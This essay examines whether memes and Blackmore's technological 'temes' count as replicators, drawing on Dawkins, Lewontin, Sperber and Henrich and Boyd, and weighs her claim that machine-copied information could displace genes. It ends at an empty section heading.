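# Memes and technological memes as replicators, and whether they would outcompete genes in a machine economy

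## Genes, memes and what makes something a replicator

The British biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word *meme* in *Memes*, chapter 11 of *The Selfish Gene*, for a unit of culture that passes between people by imitation. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. He proposed that memes evolve by selection in their own right, as genes do, and that a meme can spread even if it leads its carriers to have fewer children. The psychologist Susan Blackmore later argued that digital information which machines copy, vary and select is a third thing that evolves this way. She called its units temes (she now writes "tremes") and thought they could come to matter more than genes or memes. If she is right, genes might lose ground to something people built in an economy run largely by machines. This forecast rests on a general theory that sets surprisingly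 few conditions for what can evolve.

### Three conditions for natural selection

Darwin framed natural selection as a struggle for existence among organisms. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the argument to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). A population evolves while all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

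One of Lewontin's examples is two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose the fast strain divides every 20 minutes and the slow one every 30, and a flask starts with 100 fast cells and 900 slow ones. After two hours the fast cells have doubled six times, to 6,400, and the slow cells four times, to 14,400. The fast strain's share has risen from 10 to 31 per cent. It reaches 64 per cent after four hours and 88 per cent after six, even though no cell has died and nothing has run short. Without heredity, each new cell would get its division time at random, whatever its parent's was, and the shift towards fast cells would stop because the descendants of fast cells would be no faster than the rest.

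Lewontin noted that competition for a scarce resource is common in nature, but that selection doesn't require it. Nor does it matter why offspring resemble their parents, and he listed cultural inheritance as sufficient alongside the biological kinds. Selection can even happen without organisms. He describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues gave a copying enzyme and a supply of raw ingredients a single molecule of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) to work from. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and some of these crowded out the original. With a chemical that hinders copying in the tube, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and one mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present, so whether one kind of replicator spreads better than another can depend on the environment.

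### Replicators and vehicles

Those RNA molecules are about the simplest example there is of a *replicator*, which is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how many copies are made. Most replicators affect their own copying indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) illustrates this with a herd of deer in which the faster animals escape predators and leave more young. Deer pass down copies of their DNA but not of themselves, since every fawn is a new mixture of two parents. The genes that help to make a deer fast are the replicators, and the deer is their *vehicle*, the body that they help to build and that carries them. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word *interactor*, because the deer faces the predator as a whole, and the outcome determines which genes are passed on.

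Copies also differ in how long their lines of descent can last. The DNA in a chicken's wing dies with the chicken, but the DNA in its egg may start a line of descent with no fixed end. Dawkins expected adaptations to accumulate around copies like those in the egg. The same distinction applies to culture, where a joke that its inventor never tells dies with the inventor, like the DNA in the wing.

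### The argument of 1976

Dawkins spent ten chapters on genes, then argued in the eleventh that his theory was not limited to them. He was willing to bet that all life anywhere evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities. DNA had been the only replicator worth talking about on Earth for more than three billion years, but that need not remain so. Wherever a new kind of replicator could copy itself, he wrote, "the new replicators will tend to take over" and begin an evolution of their own, which need not serve the old. Brains that can imitate provide the conditions for this. He thought imitation would probably help the genes that made it possible, but his argument did not require it to.

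On his account, a successful replicator has three qualities. The first is longevity, though the lifespan of any single copy matters little. The "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him, but he expected copies of the tune to be around for centuries. The second is fecundity, the rate at which new copies appear, which matters much more. He suggested rough measures of it, such as citations for a scientific idea or sales figures for a style of shoe. The third is copying fidelity, the share of the content that survives one act of copying. His main example was religion. The idea of God is very old, spreads through speech, writing, music and art, and appeals to people because it offers answers to troubling questions and the promise that another world will put right the injustices of this one. The threat of hell fire is passed on with it, and each idea helps the other persist. Faith discourages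 people from looking for evidence that might undermine either.

Some of Dawkins's colleagues objected that "psychological appeal" explains nothing until one knows why brains find such ideas appealing, and that the answer must lead back to the genes that made the brains. Dawkins accepted the point about brains but replied that biologists look for an advantage to genes only because genes are replicators, so a second replicator deserves the same treatment. This is a good reply if memes are replicators, but he was least sure about that. He admitted to being on "shaky ground" about fidelity, since people alter ideas as they pass them on. Whether culture is copied accurately enough to evolve in his sense remains the standard doubt about memes. In a note to the 1989 edition, he said he was not sure that human culture has what it takes for a form of Darwinism to get going. Much of the later literature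 on memes is more confident than the chapter that started it, which he had written mainly "to cut the gene down to size", with a theory of culture as a secondary aim.

Dawkins also had to explain what memes compete for. Rival versions of a gene, called alleles, compete for the same place on a chromosome, but memes have no such places. He proposed that memes compete for attention. A brain can do only one or a few things at once, so a meme that occupies it keeps others out. Memes also compete for airtime, newspaper columns and library shelves. By 1989 he could add computers to the list of hosts (the people or machines whose resources a meme uses to get copied), since viruses and worms were already spreading by network and floppy disk.

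### What "selfish" means

Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the extra words spread because the *s* and *k* of "sake" are loud. If one singer in twenty adds them, a child who is unsure of the line will hear them above the rest and sing them next time. The singers gain nothing from the change and do not even prefer it. This is a guess, but Dawkins proposed testing it by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" and seeing whether others pick up the extra *s*.

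Calling a replicator "selfish" means only that its effects lead to more copies of it, whatever those effects do to its carriers. The word does not imply that its carriers behave selfishly. A replicator has no motives, and Dawkins says repeatedly that the language of purpose is shorthand.

Dawkins uses celibacy to illustrate how memes and genes can conflict. A gene that made its carriers celibate would vanish, except in special circumstances such as those of the social insects. But suppose that marriage leaves a priest less time and attention for his flock. An unmarried priest would then pass on more of his religion, including celibacy, to boys who have not yet decided what to do with their lives, and the habit could last for centuries among people who leave no children. Dawkins suggests this for the sake of argument and gives no figures to show that marriage does weaken a priest's influence.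 The example does show that a trait can be bad for every gene in its carrier and still persist if it can spread another way.

The vocabulary can be misleading, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that the history of a science can be described as a struggle among selfish memes, or the same events can be described as scientists choosing theories for their explanatory power. The first description seems to take control away from the scientists, but that impression comes only from the metaphor.

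### Parents, peers and teachers

Researchers who study culture distinguish three routes of transmission, and *When to retire* (2026), a paper on the evolution of teaching, gives the usual definitions. *Vertical* transmission runs from parents to their own offspring, *horizontal* transmission between members of the same generation, and *oblique* transmission from the parents' generation to young people who are not their children. Celibacy spreads obliquely, because priests teach other people's children. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman first modelled the non-parental routes mathematically in 1973, as Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024) recount in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*. For memes and genes, the important distinction is between vertical transmission and the other two routes, which are both loosely called "horizontal".

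A meme that passes only from parent to child depends on reproduction, as genes do, so if it leads people to have fewer children, it leaves fewer copies of itself. A meme that passes between unrelated people can spread through a population even if it lowers the reproduction of the people who have it. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that learning from non-parents requires a far more radical change to Darwinian models than learning from parents does.

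Some cultural traits seem to pass more strongly within families than between friends. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues surveyed American students, their parents and their friends in 1982. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, report that the earlier survey found a correlation between students and parents of 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, compared with 0.05 to 0.20 between students and friends across all topics. Their own survey covered 1,905 students at one Australian university and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. Religiosity, politics, environmentalism and health habits again ran in families, while music, media use and reading did so more weakly. These resemblances are limited evidence of cultural transmission, because parents also pass on genes and people choose friends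 who are already like them. Still, if the pattern is roughly right, it complicates Dawkins's choice of examples. Tunes fit his account, but religion, his most developed example of a meme as an independent replicator, is among the traits most closely tied to family.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson argue that genes build brains that learn readily from strangers because doing so is beneficial on average. People can copy a useful technique from whoever has it, and the benefits of the useful things they copy outweigh the harm from the bad ones. Teaching strangers is harder to explain, since the benefit goes to people who do not carry the teacher's genes. *When to retire* presents a model in which a stage of life after reproduction, devoted to teaching, can evolve even among entirely unrelated individuals.

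### Rebellion, and the book at fifty

Dawkins ended the chapter on what he called a note of qualified hope: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." He argued that genes and memes have no foresight, while people can imagine the future and agree to give up a short-term advantage for a long-term one that would leave everyone better off. Critics complained that this contradicted the rest of the book. It probably doesn't, since people whose brains were built by genes can still act in ways that reduce the spread of those genes, for example by staying celibate. The argument is weaker on cooperation, because one person's foresight is not enough if everybody else goes on copying whatever gives an immediate advantage, and Dawkins says little in the chapter about how an agreement to stop would hold.

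Critics renewed the charge of determinism when the book turned fifty. The anniversary edition of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (2026) came out in June, by which time the book had sold millions of copies and been translated into more than 30 languages. Some responses were warm. Weir (2026), in *Crystallising Darwinism*, still found it an essential explanation of the evolution of life. Brown (2026), in *Not selfish — and not really genes*, judged it all true, provided the reader understands that "selfish" does not mean selfish and "gene" does not mean gene.

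The historian of biology Nathaniel Comfort was much more critical of the book in *Nature*. Coyne (2026), in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50*, quotes him as saying that he is troubled by the determinism "baked into" the book and by its treatment of organisms as passive, and that it implies traits such as aggression are hard-wired. Comfort recommends broader accounts of evolution, which give more weight to development and to the ways organisms alter their surroundings. Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, replies that most of these phenomena fit within existing theory and that selfish genes need not produce selfish animals. He agrees that the book treats organisms as passive, but argues that this is correct because the behaviour by which they affect the spread of genes is itself a product of genes.

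Coyne has the better argument about aggression. The passage he quotes from Comfort also confuses two key terms by calling the organism both a "vehicle" and a "mere 'replicator'", when the distinction is meant to show that an organism is a vehicle and not a replicator. But Coyne's defence of passivity fits poorly with chapter 11, where Dawkins proposed to throw out the gene "as the sole basis of our ideas on evolution". If memes evolve, some of what people do is not a product of genes in Coyne's sense. Meme theory has been less successful than the rest of the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it has drawn wide popular attention but is not well established among scientists, most of whom model cultural evolution without it.

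### Three ways to be outcompeted

The idea that humans might be breeding their own replacements is much older than the concept of the meme. In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. Butler wrote that machines were advancing much faster than animals and plants, and that usefulness to people played the same role for machines that natural selection plays for living things. He expected machines eventually to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and to treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs, which he thought would probably leave humans better off. Machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, at least until they had their own reproductive organs, although Butler noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery. He ended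 the letter by calling, in a serious tone, for the destruction of every machine.

Butler's humans have lost something, but they have not died out. A claim that one replicator will outcompete another can mean that it will take a larger share of resources, gain more influence over what evolves next, or drive the other to extinction, and one of these can easily happen without another.

In the flask of bacteria, the slow strain fell from 90 per cent of the cells to 12 per cent in six hours, even though its numbers rose about 4,000-fold. The share held by genes could shrink in the same way, with the human population growing while a smaller and smaller part of the world's energy and working time went into human bodies and children. A falling share leads to falling numbers only once a resource runs short.

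Butler's horses may be numerous, but they lack influence because people decide which ones breed. Culture already has some of this power over human genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dairy farming, a cultural invention that apparently caused the genetic ability to digest milk in adulthood to spread. A replicator can therefore become more numerous even as something else begins to determine its future.

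When two variants compete for one place and nothing offsets the better one's advantage, the other usually goes extinct. Lewontin cites an evening primrose in which one type of pollen fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as its rival; unopposed, that advantage would cut the rival's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations. Genes and memes do not compete for one place, however, and a meme carried in brains cannot outlast them. A closer parallel is Lewontin's example of mouse genes that get into more than their share of sperm but make males sterile when inherited from both parents. In a small population such a gene can spread to every animal, and the population then dies out, along with the gene. A meme for celibacy would end the same way if everyone adopted it. Technological memes (temes) could survive the loss of their human hosts only if machines could build, power and repair one another without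 people, which Butler thought was a very long way off.

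## Whether culture is copied accurately enough to evolve

Dawkins had reason to be unsure about copying fidelity, because copying errors compound. Suppose that each person who retells a story keeps 90 per cent of what they heard and that nothing restores the rest. About 35 per cent of the original remains after ten retellings, and about 12 per cent after twenty. At a fidelity of 99.9 per cent, about 99 per cent remains after ten retellings, and losing half would take nearly 700. A tune that spreads 5 per cent faster than its rivals gains little from that advantage if it has become a different tune after a dozen singers.

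Folk tales are a puzzle on this arithmetic, because people told many of them aloud for centuries and they are still recognisable. Either people copy far more accurately than they seem to, or something restores the lost content.

### Cultural attractors

The social and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2011), in *Cultural Attractors*, argues that culture can stay stable even when people don't copy it closely. He imagines a person who has only ever heard a version of Little Red Riding Hood that ends when the wolf eats the child. He guesses that this person would either not retell the story or would give it a happy ending. Not retelling it is selection, while changing the ending is what he calls attraction. Tellers keep altering the tale, but their changes tend to cancel out because they move it towards the same few forms, which he calls *cultural attractors*. These exist because people share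 features of mind, body and surroundings that bias how they interpret and reproduce things. Round numbers, for example, are attractors because they are easy to remember. Stone Age hunters who learned to make bows from their elders mainly wanted to shoot well, and since there are a limited number of ways to make a good bow, the bows stayed much the same without close copying.

If Sperber is right, a resemblance between two cultural items is poor evidence that anyone copied one from the other. In an earlier chapter, *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that two items can be very similar and causally linked without any memetic inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a cake. A guest eats a slice of Victoria sponge, likes it and bakes one at home. The two recipes may match, but the guest already knew his and did not work it out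 from the taste. The slice only prompted him to bake.

Sperber also compared what happens when people copy a shapeless scribble with what happens when they copy a five-pointed star that someone has drawn a little unevenly (discussed in Blackmore 2010, *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*). If each person in a chain copies the previous person's drawing, the scribble drifts, and an observer could probably put the copies in order. The star doesn't drift, because people recognise it and draw a star. Dawkins sees this as accurate copying that is "self-normalising", since the flaws in one person's star aren't passed on. Sperber sees no copying here, because everyone in the chain could already draw a star.

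Both descriptions fit the facts, so it seems more useful to ask how much information passes from one person to the next. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Replicate after reading*, distinguishes *evocation*, which triggers something the receiver already has, from *extraction*, in which the receiver uses prior knowledge to decode something new. Someone who names one of a thousand tales that a listener knows by heart passes on only about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item in a thousand. With a new story, the listener already knows the words but has to get their order from the teller. Sperber's objection is therefore compatible with the existence of memes, but it means that many of them pass on much less information than they appear to.

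### Accurate inheritance from inaccurate copying

Sperber and the anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer went further, arguing that if people reconstruct ideas inaccurately, selective copying cannot keep traditions stable or gradually improve them. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted the premise but built three mathematical models in which the conclusion does not follow.

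In the first model, each person's belief is a number between 0 and 1. A belief of 0 means the Moon is a conscious being with moods and goals, 1 means it is a big rock, and values in between are mixtures, such as a Moon that controls its colour but not its path. Both ends are attractors. In the simulation, each act of learning halves the distance to one of them, and others are 5 per cent more likely to learn from a person at 1 than from a person at 0. Within a few rounds almost everyone is close to one end or the other, and from then on the population behaves as if it held two discrete memes with slightly different fitness. If 40 per cent of people start on the rock side, that view takes roughly 50 rounds to reach 90 per cent. Sperber offered strong attractors as a reason to doubt that culture has replicators, but in this model they can make culture behave as though it has them. This requires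 at least two attractors, because if every version of a tale drifts to the same happy ending, there is no lasting variation for selection to act on.

The second model is about error. There are two possible beliefs, A and B, and a learner misreads the belief of the person they observe with probability *u*. If a share *q* of the population holds A, the share among the next set of learners is

*q′* = (1 − 2*u*)*q* + *u*.

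Henrich and Boyd set *u*, the chance that a learner misreads another person's belief, at 0.2. If each learner copies one person, a population that starts entirely with A falls to 80 per cent, 68 per cent and 61 per cent A in three rounds, and ends up split evenly between A and B. Suppose instead that each learner observes ten people, with the same chance of misreading each one, and adopts whichever belief seems most common. When everyone holds A, a learner adopts B only after misreading at least half of the ten, which leads to B about 2 per cent of the time if a coin toss settles ties. The population then settles at about 97 per cent A. A population that started with B would stay mostly B, so two neighbouring groups could keep different traditions in the same environment even though their members misread each other a fifth of the time.

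This simple habit corrects a lot of errors, but only if the beliefs are discrete and learners observe enough people and tend to follow the majority (Henrich and Boyd cite much psychological evidence that people do). The errors must also be independent. If everyone mishears a line of a song in the same way, as may have happened with "Auld Lang Syne", listening to ten singers is no better than listening to one. Following the majority also holds back rare improvements, so a new variant needs a large advantage to spread. In the model, A spreads readily when the people who hold it are twice as successful as the rest. Genes are copied so accurately that tiny advantages can accumulate over millions of years, which this mechanism does not allow. Henrich and Boyd reply that selection on culture is probably much stronger than selection on genes, since innovations spread over decades.

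The third model does without discrete beliefs altogether. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of *N* learners, and no one ever succeeds exactly. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary by an amount *β*, and occasionally a lucky learner does better than the person they copied. Average skill changes in each round by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill therefore accumulates if the group is large enough for its luckiest members to make up for the usual loss. The group needs about 84 learners when *α* is five times *β*, and about 616 when it is seven times *β*. Random variation in the copies helps, because it produces more lucky accidents. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost technologies over the past 8,000 years, after their population suddenly fell. The model assumes that learners can tell who is best, which is easier with canoes than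 with medicines.

Richerson and Boyd base their position on results like these. They wrote in 2005 that "cultural variants are not replicators", but they have no doubt that culture evolves. Blackmore replies that a replicator cannot require perfect copies, because perfect copying would leave no variation to select. That is correct, but it only counts against a very strict definition. She also argues that human imitation is clearly good enough to support cumulative evolution, so memes should count as replicators. The third model seems to undermine this inference, because its skills improve round after round even though no two people ever have the same version. Evidence that culture evolves is therefore not enough to establish that it contains a second replicator, or to support the forecast that technological memes will displace genes.

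### Units, lineages and design

Another objection, made by the philosopher William Wimsatt in *Genes, Memes, and Cultural Heredity* (1999), is that ideas and technologies have no fixed parentage, whereas each copy of a gene descends from one earlier copy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, someone may come to believe in God because of one charismatic evangelist, two parents or a whole community of believers. A further objection is that no one thing in culture plays the role of the gene. A potter's plan, her hand movements and the finished pot can all vary by accident, and the next potter might copy any of these variations. Without clear lines of descent, researchers are unlikely to find anything like Mendel's laws for culture, or to be able to apply the standard models of population genetics.

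The anthropologist Adam Kuper objects that ideas do not come in separate pieces, since an idea about God is bound up with the rest of a particular religion. Defenders of memes reply that genes depend on context too, because the same stretch of DNA can have different effects in different organisms. This answers the objection only in part, because a cell can copy a stretch of DNA whatever its effects, but nobody can acquire a belief in relativity without learning a good deal of other physics. Blackmore adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that a meme is the smallest element that replicates reliably and often, a definition that includes the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. She adds that memes need not be neat units, which is reasonable but makes them hard to count.

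Critics also point out that people change ideas on purpose, while mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, replies that blind variation may be more effective but that evolution does not require it. Lewontin's three conditions support her, because none of them concerns where variation comes from. But directed variation affects how much selection explains. If engineers calculate the loads on a bridge, draw one design and build it, and the bridge stands, the calculation explains most of its shape.

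### The closure of the Journal of Memetics

Supporters of memes founded the online *Journal of Memetics* in 1997. One of its editors, Bruce Edmonds, warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002) that the field had reached "a crunch point" and would be "selected out" unless it became more than a conceptual framework. The journal closed in 2005 because it received too few good submissions. It had published 41 original studies, by Chvaja's count in *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (2020).

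Edmonds gave his verdict in the last issue, and New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes it at length. He distinguished a broad approach, which builds evolutionary models of communication and social life, from a narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes. He judged that the broad approach was continuing under other names and that the narrow one had failed. He complained that much of memetics only redescribed things, and that being able to describe a phenomenon a certain way does not show that it has the corresponding properties. He also thought memeticists had been far too ambitious, trying to explain religion in general or consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models.

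One part of Edmonds's case was weak. He had plotted mentions of memetics in Google Scholar and found a steep fall after 2001. When the meme enthusiast Tim Tyler repeated the search in 2008, he found that mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006, and he attributed the apparent fall to the time Google takes to index new papers. Tyler is probably right about the graph. But the count includes mentions by critics, and it doesn't measure whether memetics had produced any discoveries.

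Chvaja blames the time memeticists spent arguing about what memes were and where they were. They argued about this because they had inherited from Dawkins the idea that evolution needs discrete units. Some placed memes inside brains and others outside, and Dawkins changed his mind between 1976 and 1982. Meanwhile, researchers on gene-culture coevolution, the school of Boyd and Richerson, built models and tested them. Blackmore disagrees and says it was mostly critics who worried about units, but the memeticists' competing definitions suggest otherwise.

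Blackmore and two colleagues tried to measure the fitness of a tune separately from its popularity. They planned to let children play the openings of four symphonies as often as they liked, to see whether the children would choose Beethoven's Fifth most often. The experiment failed because every child old enough to do the task already knew the music, including a five-year-old who said he had heard all of the tunes in *Peter and the Wolf*.

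Later work by Boudry and his colleague Steije Hofhuis is more substantial because it makes a historical claim and doesn't just redescribe events. They found that the persecutors in the witch-hunts in the German city of Trier did not profit and that whole communities suffered. They concluded that beliefs about witchcraft had evolved to spread without substantially benefiting anyone. But theories of cultural evolution without memes also allow harmful beliefs to spread. In a 2019 blog post that Chvaja quotes, Blackmore herself asked whether memetics differs from conventional cultural evolution theory, and wrote that if it doesn't, "I might as well give up on memetics!"

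### Copying the soup and copying the recipe

Blackmore accepts that people copy many memes badly, but she thinks the copying is becoming more accurate. Genes have had about four billion years to develop accurate copying machinery, and memes have had a few million at most. *Evolution and Memes* (Blackmore, 2001) describes one way copying improves, a shift from copying a product to copying the instructions for making it.

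Her example is a new pumpkin soup. Suppose a second cook tastes it and tries to work out how to make it, a third does the same with the second cook's version, and so on. Each cook copies the earlier mistakes, so at 90 per cent fidelity the tenth soup has only 35 per cent of the original in it. If the first cook writes the recipe down and the others all work from accurate copies of it, each may still get 10 per cent wrong. But the tenth soup is now about 90 per cent right, because one cook's mistakes don't affect the next cook's soup. Instructions also last longer than soup, and any number of people can use them.

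Organisms pass on the instructions for building a body, not the body itself. Blackmore was born with two fingers fused together, but her children have normal hands, because she passed on her genes and not the shape of her hand. Modern manufacturing is similar. A person who likes a friend's car buys one that a factory built from the same plans, so the new car doesn't have the scratches on the friend's door. This weakens another common objection, that culture is "Lamarckian" (that changes acquired during a lifetime pass to the next generation), at least for goods made from a stored master copy. Gossip and funny faces have no master copy, so this argument doesn't cover them.

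Storing the instructions digitally reduces errors further. The philosopher of biology John Wilkins argues in *dreams of memes and replicator machines*, on his blog Evolving Thoughts, that a replicator in Dawkins's sense needs accurate information with a digital structure. The usual examples of memes, such as wearing a baseball cap backwards, lack that structure. A computer file has it, and survives copying for much the same reason as the five-pointed star. The receiving machine only has to distinguish 0s from 1s, so it copies a slightly blurred 1 as a clean 1. In effect, engineers have given each digit two strong attractors. Unlike a drawing of a star, which can carry little beyond the fact that it is a star, a long string of digits can carry a book that the receiving machine has never stored before.

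### What changes when the copying is digital

The objection that culture is copied too inaccurately does not apply to digital copies. Most of Sperber's objection does not apply either, because a copied file gets its content from the earlier file, not from anything their readers have in common. Sperber himself excludes printing and internet forwarding from his account because he counts them as strict replication. This exception was small when most culture passed through speech and demonstration, but it covers a large part of what machines now copy.

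It covers only the copying of the file, however. A recipe can pass through a thousand computers without an error and still be made incorrectly by the first cook who tries it. Errors can also enter whenever a person or a program paraphrases a text and passes on the paraphrase, so the accuracy of copying among AI agents has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the reliability of their hard drives.

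Digital copying does little to answer the other objections. A file has exact boundaries, but people may want to copy it for just one joke, chart or useful function, which they can then put into something else. Lineages stay separate while machines only duplicate files, but they merge when a programmer combines code from twenty projects. Henrich and Boyd's models suggest that neither problem stops evolution, but both make it hard to tell which variant is outcompeting the others, and therefore whether it is displacing anything.

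Directed variation probably becomes more important because digital material is so easy to edit. A company that rewrites its software every week in response to complaints makes most of the variation deliberately and also chooses which version to distribute. The copying is accurate enough to meet Dawkins's standard, but as long as the company controls both the changes and the selection, the software evolves much as a dog breed does under a breeder.

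## Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore thinks people are losing this kind of control. On her account, machines are starting to vary and select digital information as well as copy it. Once they do all three, the information will evolve whether or not the machines' makers want it to.

For years Blackmore called everything that people copy a meme, whether it was a spoken word or a website. She had often wondered if the "artificial" ones deserved their own name, but she could find no principled place to draw the line, and she thought a false distinction was worse than none. She changed her mind when she was invited to write about culture on other planets. Blackmore (2010) proposed the word *teme*, short for technological meme, in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, a chapter she had submitted in December 2007. She presented the idea to a much larger audience in a TED lecture,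 *Memes and "temes"* (2008). By 2009 she was also suggesting *treme*, for tertiary meme, the name that heads Blackmore's own list of her work on the subject, *Tremes*.

### From apes to search engines

Blackmore's account starts with genes, which build bodies that carry them around. One of the animals they built, an ape that walked upright, became able to imitate perhaps two and a half million years ago. Blackmore doesn't claim to know why, but she mentions Richerson and Boyd's suggestion that a shifting climate made it easier to copy skills from others than to learn each one afresh. An animal that could copy a useful skill, such as lighting a fire, could also copy a useless habit, such as wearing feathers, so some of what spread was useless from the start.

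In *The Meme Machine* (1999), Blackmore explained the growth of the human brain by *memetic drive*. Once people lived among memes, selection favoured genes for brains that were good at copying whatever memes were then successful. Better copiers spread more memes, which made skill at copying matter even more. The result is a brain that uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, though it makes up only 2 per cent of its weight, and that makes birth dangerous. Other theories explain why such a demanding organ evolved by some benefit to the genes, such as better tools. Blackmore thinks that even language began as a parasite, a set of sounds that spread because people copied them, and that humans adapted to it afterwards.

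She calls this an arms race between genes and memes, which is a little misleading because it suggests that memes enlarged the brain against the interests of genes. A gene for a bigger brain spreads only if its carriers leave more surviving children than their neighbours do. But memes can affect who leaves more children. If people prefer good singers and storytellers as mates, large brains can spread despite their drawbacks, even when the whole group would be better fed with smaller ones. This may have happened, but we would also expect large brains if the benefits of imitation to survival and reproduction simply outweighed those drawbacks, so the drawbacks don't favour her account over the usual one.

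People then built things that store and copy memes. Writing, invented about 5,000 years ago, preserved memes for longer than speech could. Printing made the copies more accurate and far more numerous, and it moved the copying from human hands to a machine. People still wrote the books and chose which ones to buy. In the last step of Blackmore's sequence, machines take over those two jobs as well. As examples, her 2010 essay *Temes* cites programs that recombined old texts into new essays or poems and, above all, search engines.

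Blackmore thinks computers that people built to hold memes are becoming the copying machinery for temes, just as bodies that genes built became the copying machinery for memes. This parallel finally persuaded her that a new name was justified.

### Parasites instead of a leash

In 1981, Charles Lumsden and the biologist E. O. Wilson argued that natural selection on genes will "keep culture on a leash". People may pick up customs that leave them with fewer children, but selection will favour brains that resist such customs, so culture can't stray far. Richerson and Boyd agree that genes constrain culture in this way, but they compare culture to a big, clever dog on the leash.

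Blackmore rejects the image because it implies that genetic advantage ultimately determines what culture can become. She compares genes and memes to a host and a parasite. A parasite has its own way of getting copied, so it can spread while harming or even killing its host. The two may also adapt to each other until both benefit, as she thinks humans and their early memes did.

Disease organisms that pass from parent to child tend to be milder than those that pass between unrelated hosts, because they depend on the host surviving to reproduce. Blackmore suggests that early memes likewise passed mostly within families, which may be part of the reason our ancestors survived them. Memes now pass increasingly between peers, and she thinks this may make them more dangerous. The argument is reasonable, but she offers no measurements of the harm done by memes that spread by each route.

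The parasite and the leash are also closer than Blackmore suggests. A harmful parasite selects for resistance in its host, and Wilson's leash is little more than that resistance. The disagreement is largely about whether genes can respond in time. Genes can hardly respond to something that has existed for only a few decades, so the more relevant leash on temes is held by people, who build the machines, supply the power, and could in principle stop doing so.

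### Energy, and who is still needed

Blackmore (2014), in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, predicted that the new process would require enormous resources, and that people would probably be unable to refuse without giving up communication technologies they love. Her 2010 essay had said that people willingly provide ever more energy for the internet, and that the human role "becomes ever less significant" as temes multiply. Blackmore's *The Next Replicator* (2015) said that the world was already making more phones than babies each day.

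The mechanism here is ordinary demand, though Blackmore's wording can hide this. She told the TED audience that people will think they are choosing brain implants and drugs that keep them awake, "but the temes are making us do it". Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) objected that she was giving ideas a personality, with drives and desires. Like Dawkins, she meant such language only as shorthand, but it leaves out details the forecast depends on: who buys the implant, who sells it and what would happen to someone who refused it.

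Rising energy use is weak evidence for temes (technological memes). Blackmore predicts it, but it would also happen if people simply wanted more computing and paid for it. Better evidence would be a large and growing amount of computation that no customer had asked for and no owner could explain.

Blackmore's forecast has two thresholds. Temes can evolve once machines carry out copying, variation and selection, which is the first threshold. The second comes when machines can also build, repair and power one another. In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, Blackmore (2009) says humans would become dispensable only then, since temes "still need us to build their machines, and to run the power stations". In the TED lecture, she said she didn't think the second threshold was that close.

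She has sometimes blurred the two. In 2015 a correspondent suggested to her that people could turn off the electricity. Residua's *Genes, Memes, Temes* (2015) quotes her reply that the system would keep going as long as one copy of the internet's protocols survived "and a few people have solar-powered devices". Her reply describes a network that would be hard to destroy but would still depend on people.

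In her chapter on other planets, Blackmore lists six possible outcomes once a third replicator takes hold. In the worst, it ruins the planet and destroys all life and itself. In another, it kills the species that made it, but simpler life survives. It might also outlast everything else, which would require machines that maintain themselves. The three replicators might coexist, humans and machines might merge, or a fourth replicator might appear as machine cultures spread between planets and compete. Blackmore assigns no probabilities to these outcomes.

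She does give a formula, adapted from the astronomer Frank Drake's equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that could communicate with us:

*N* = *n* × *f*R1 × *f*R2 × *f*R3 × *L*.

Blackmore adapted Drake's equation by replacing its term for intelligence with terms for replicators. In her version, *n* is the number of planets in the galaxy, and *f*R1 is the fraction on which a first replicator survives. The next two terms are the fractions of the remaining planets on which a second and then a third survive, and *L* is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third persists. If each replicator had an even chance of surviving, one planet in eight would reach the third. Blackmore says that nobody knows enough to fill in the real values. One planet is too little evidence to estimate how dangerous the present step is, but the formula shows why she thinks the galaxy's silence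 might be a bad sign.

### Does anything pass the test?

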